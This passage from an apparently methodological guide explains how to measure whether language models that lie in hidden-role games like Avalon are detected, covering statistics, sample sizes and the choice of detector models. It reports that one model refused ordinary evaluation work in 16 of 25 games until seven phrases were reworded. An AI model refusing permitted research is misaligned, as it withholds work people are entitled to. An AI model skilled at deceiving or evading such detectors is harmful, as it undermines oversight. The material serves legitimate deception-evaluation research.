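| Effect of lying | 2 points | 12 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −3 to 7 points | 7 to 17 points |
| d′ | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The main result is 12 − 2, or 10 points. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* over the four conditions, where *p* is each condition's accusation rate and *n* is its number of games. That comes to 3.6 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 3.6, or about 3 to 17 points.

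The liar's accusation rate rose from 27 to 45 percent, and the honest player's rate rose by 8 points. Those 8 points are an outsider effect, so only the other 10 points of the liar's increase are related to lying. Without truthful controls, an evaluator might have attributed all 18 points to lies that no longer worked.

The evaluator should also compare d′, since percentage points can mislead. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, give a standard approximation for its variance, in which each of the two rates contributes

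*p*(1 − *p*) / (*n* × φ(*z*)²)

Here φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at the *z* for that rate. In the example, d′ is 0.25 higher among varied voices (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.45), so both measures lead to the same conclusion.

The approximation needs a reasonable number of games. Jeff Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, found that the usual confidence interval is quite accurate once each condition has about 50 to 100 trials. He also showed why the conditions should have the same number of trials. He simulated two groups of people with the same ability, one with 20 trials of each kind per person and the other with 80. The group with fewer trials had a significantly higher d′ in 8.8 percent of the simulated experiments, instead of the expected 2.5 percent.

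### What the possible results would mean

| Result | What it supports | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lying makes no difference in either population | The model's lies do not give it away | The detector is too weak to notice, or the role required little deception |
| Lying makes a difference only among varied voices | The copies were hiding the liar | The other models asked better questions and drew out more mistakes |
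| Lying makes the same difference in both | The shared voice had little to do with the detection rate | The experiment was too small to find a difference |
| Lying makes more difference among copies | Varied manners distract the detector, as in the simple model of suspicion | The other models' conversations were longer or more confusing |
| The outsider draws more accusations whether or not it lies | An outsider effect | A leaked model name, or technical faults that made the player seem odd |

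The last result can occur together with any of the others, as it does in the invented data.

A liar could be harder to find among copies for at least two reasons. The reader may lose track of who said what, or the honest copies may become as defensive as the liar once the accusations start. But better questions from the other models in the mixed group would produce the same numbers, even with the same outside reader in every game. To check for this, the evaluator can add a condition where the other players are still copies but have different voices, or pass the mixed group's messages through one rewriter. If the liar is easier to find among copies with different voices, better questioning can't be the reason.

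A result of "the same in both" is informative only if the confidence interval is narrow. With 660 games per condition, the margin is about 7 points either way, so a main result of zero would still be compatible with a modest effect of the shared voice.

### A liar who should be caught

When lying makes no difference in any of the results, the detector may be unable to catch any liar. The evaluator therefore needs a positive control, which is a liar so clumsy that a working detector should catch it.

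Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a useful model for the full test in *AVCORP*. They had language models write the dialogue for 250 games of Avalon, in which two of five players secretly sabotage missions, and assigned each liar one of three skill levels. Liars at the lowest level are prone to obvious mistakes such as contradicting themselves, while those at the middle level are competent but slip occasionally.

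An evaluator could instruct the player under test to change its alibi halfway through the game. If the reader accuses this clumsy liar 60 percent of the time and an honest player 25 percent of the time, about 30 games of each kind are enough to establish the difference. The clumsy liar should play both among varied voices and among copies of the same model. A reader that catches it among varied voices but misses it among copies is probably confusing the speakers, which would be good evidence that identical voices are a problem.

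A reader who catches a blatant contradiction may still miss something subtler. A second control at the middle level of skill would better show what the reader can miss.

### How many games to run

The usual standard is 80 percent power at 5 percent significance. This means that the experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, and a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of games needed in each condition is approximately

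*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the conditions] / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect. This is the simplest case of a formula that Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for comparing language models.

Kao and colleagues reported detection rates of 52.27 percent for GPT-4o and 58.62 percent for people. These rates give a sum of 0.249 + 0.243 = 0.492 and a δ of 0.0635, so confirming the gap would take about 960 independent games per group. With 35 and 28 games, they had an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap only if it was at least about 35 percentage points.

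The main result of the four-condition experiment has four sources of error. If all the rates are near 30 percent, the sum is 4 × 0.21 = 0.84, and detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 660 games per condition, or 2,640 in all. At Carrot-Parsnip's 2 to 3 cents a game, that is roughly $53 to $79, plus the cost of the outside reader. (Stronger models cost more. A single Claude Sonnet 4.5 among cheap models raised the price to about 10 cents a game, which would make the total $264.)

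| Difference to detect, rates near 30% | Lying against honest, one population | Main result, both populations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 83 per condition, 166 in all | 165 per condition, 660 in all |
| 10 points | 330 per condition, 660 in all | 660 per condition, 2,640 in all |
| 5 points | 1,320 per condition, 2,640 in all | 2,640 per condition, 10,560 in all |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of games, so it is worth deciding beforehand how small a difference would matter.

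Pairing can reduce the number of games needed when two detectors read the same transcripts. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a programming benchmark with 84 tasks, could typically detect a gap of 9.2 points between two models by comparing them task by task, but only a gap of 18.3 points by comparing their overall averages. Pairing therefore had about the same effect as quadrupling the number of tasks. Games with the same names and seats can also be paired, but the benefit will probably be smaller because the conversations soon diverge.

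The evaluator can also have the reader judge each transcript several times and average the answers. In an example by Evan Miller, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third compared with asking once, and asking four times reduces it by half. Further repeats help less and less because they don't reduce the variance that comes from differences between questions.

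Kao and colleagues set the reader's temperature to zero to make their results repeatable, but this is not a substitute because it can make a close call look like a certainty. A reader that would otherwise name Dev 60 percent of the time and Finn 40 percent of the time may name Dev every time at temperature zero.

### Counting each game once

A common error is to treat every day, vote or player in a game as an independent observation. If Dev makes one foolish remark on day 1, it can affect all five votes that day and every later transcript. The same approximation used for surveys gives the number of independent observations that the data are worth:

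effective number = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

*N* is the total number of observations, *m* is the number per game, and ρ is the correlation between observations from the same game. Kao and colleagues had 111 transcripts, an average of 3.17 per game. If the correlation were 0.5, these would provide about as much information as 53 independent transcripts.

Correcting for grouped data can greatly increase the standard error. Evan Miller found that it tripled on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

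The easiest solution is to score each game once. An evaluator who wants to use every day or vote can instead use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole games at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. Several thousand repeats give a confidence interval. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) does this with 5,000 repeats, because the players in a game share its history. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) also keeps both players of a game together when it shuffles the data for a significance test. Shuffling them separately would make chance findings look significant too often.

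If the agents remember earlier games, even whole games are not independent. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) then resamples entire runs of games.

### Choosing the detector

The choice of detector can affect the result more than the lying does. Saad and colleagues had several models read the same 25 Avalon games and identify the two liars among four candidates. Random guessing would succeed 16.7 percent of the time.

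| Reader | Games in which it named exactly the two liars |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for its reasoning | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B, also asked to label each player's tactics | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B, best version trained for the task | 72% |

With 25 games, the smaller gaps could easily be luck, but the range from 24 to 72 percent is very large given that the lies were identical. An evaluator who had used only the weakest reader might have concluded that the liars were excellent.

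Even 16.7 percent is too low a baseline for this game, because a failed mission must have included a liar. Saad and colleagues worked out which pairs of liars were consistent with the mission results in each of their 250 games. Choosing at random among those pairs, without reading the dialogue, would be right about 32 percent of the time.

Their results also show how scoring and refusals can mislead. Accusing all four candidates would give an F1 score of 0.667, above DeepSeek's 0.62, without distinguishing the liars from the others. Claude Opus 5.5 at first refused to continue in 16 of the 25 games, apparently because the prompt seemed to be trying to extract its private reasoning. After Saad and colleagues reworded seven phrases, it answered every time. Counting those refusals as failures would have placed Claude, one of the best models at finding the liars, among the worst.

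The reader should also come from a different model family than the players. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues had models from four families choose between pairs of answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other judges. *Play Favorites* (2025), however, found such a bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. The judges in both studies were rating quality, not honesty. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, is a closer parallel to an accusation. Its judges were slightly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family.

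Kao and colleagues used OpenAI models for both the reader and the players. General leniency probably did little harm there, since the reader had to name two players and all ten ran on the same model. But in a mixed group, a lenient reader could accuse somebody other than the player under test, which would hide part of the outsider effect.

To measure this bias, the evaluator can follow Awuni and colleagues by comparing different readers' accusations of the same players. Comparing one reader's accusations of different players doesn't isolate the bias, because some models may be worse liars. When Awuni and colleagues tried the equivalent of this second comparison, it mostly measured which models gave better answers.

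Two or three readers from different model families are a sensible safeguard, but adding many more helps little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their mistakes overlapped so much that the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 percent of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven.

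Casey and colleagues used a small panel well in the main *Four Bridges* experiment. Their three judges came from different companies than any of the players and labelled messages without knowing the roles or the outcome. Three people also classified 24 of the games and agreed with the panel 85 percent of the time on average. An evaluator of a hidden-role game already knows who the liar is, so it is best to report each reader's results as well as the majority's.

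### Keeping messages the same length

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on models that check other models' work, suggests that a longer explanation could make errors harder to spot or just make the checker more suspicious. Message length can influence a reader in the same two ways, but only the first would lower d′. The second would change the detection rate by shifting the bias, *C*.

Models will probably differ less in message length than GPT-4o and people did in Kao and colleagues' games, but a talkative model among terse ones may still attract attention. The evaluator should put the same word limit in every player's prompt and then check the average length for each role and population. A limit in the prompt is better than cutting messages off afterwards, which could remove the end of an alibi. The platform that Casey and colleagues used cut long messages without telling the sender, so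 they had to classify each game twice, by what the informed agent wrote and by what the others received. The two classifications differed in 13 of 392 games.

### Deciding the analysis in advance

An evaluator who tries several models, prompts and detectors will probably find a striking result somewhere. With ten independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

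The evaluator should write down the main comparison, the number of games and the rules for excluding data before running the experiment. Pilot games can help fix the prompts, but should not count towards the result. Awuni and colleagues divided their prompts into 134 for exploration and 66 for confirmation before the analysis. They also dropped a fifth model family, Falcon, under rules they had set before calculating any bias. Its judge had declared a tie 88.5 percent of the time, so leaving it out was reasonable, but readers would have had less reason to trust that decision if it had come after the results.

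For any further comparisons, the Python library *evalci* (2026) can adjust the significance tests for the number of comparisons. It also calculates sample sizes and accounts for grouped data.

### A version for a small budget

An evaluator can run all four conditions at 165 games each for $13 to $20, at 2 to 3 cents a game. These 660 games are enough to detect a main result of 20 points. Another 30 games with a clumsy liar in each population add less than $2. One outside reader is enough to begin with, because others can read the saved transcripts later.

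An evaluator can start even more cheaply by running only the two conditions among copies, with 83 games each, for $3 to $5. If the reader accuses the liar much more often than the honest player, the liar is at least partly detectable despite the shared voice. If the rates are similar and the reader catches the clumsy liar, the varied-voices conditions are worth paying for. The evaluator should then run all four conditions with new games, since the first games influenced the decision to continue.

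### What to report

- The rules, the numbers of players and liars, whether the detector could name nobody, and the chance rate, including what a reader could work out without the dialogue.
- The exact models, prompts, temperatures and word limits, for detectors as well as players.
- How many games each condition had, and how many the evaluator reran or excluded, with reasons. Refusals belong here too.
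- The accusation rates in all four conditions, with d′, *C* and confidence intervals that treat the game as the unit.
- How often each detector caught the clumsy liar in each population.
- The accuracy of the speaker and role classifiers, next to what shuffled labels would give.
- Average message length by role and population.
- Every comparison the evaluator made, marked as planned or exploratory.
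- The full transcripts, with the roles in a separate file so that others can try their own detectors.
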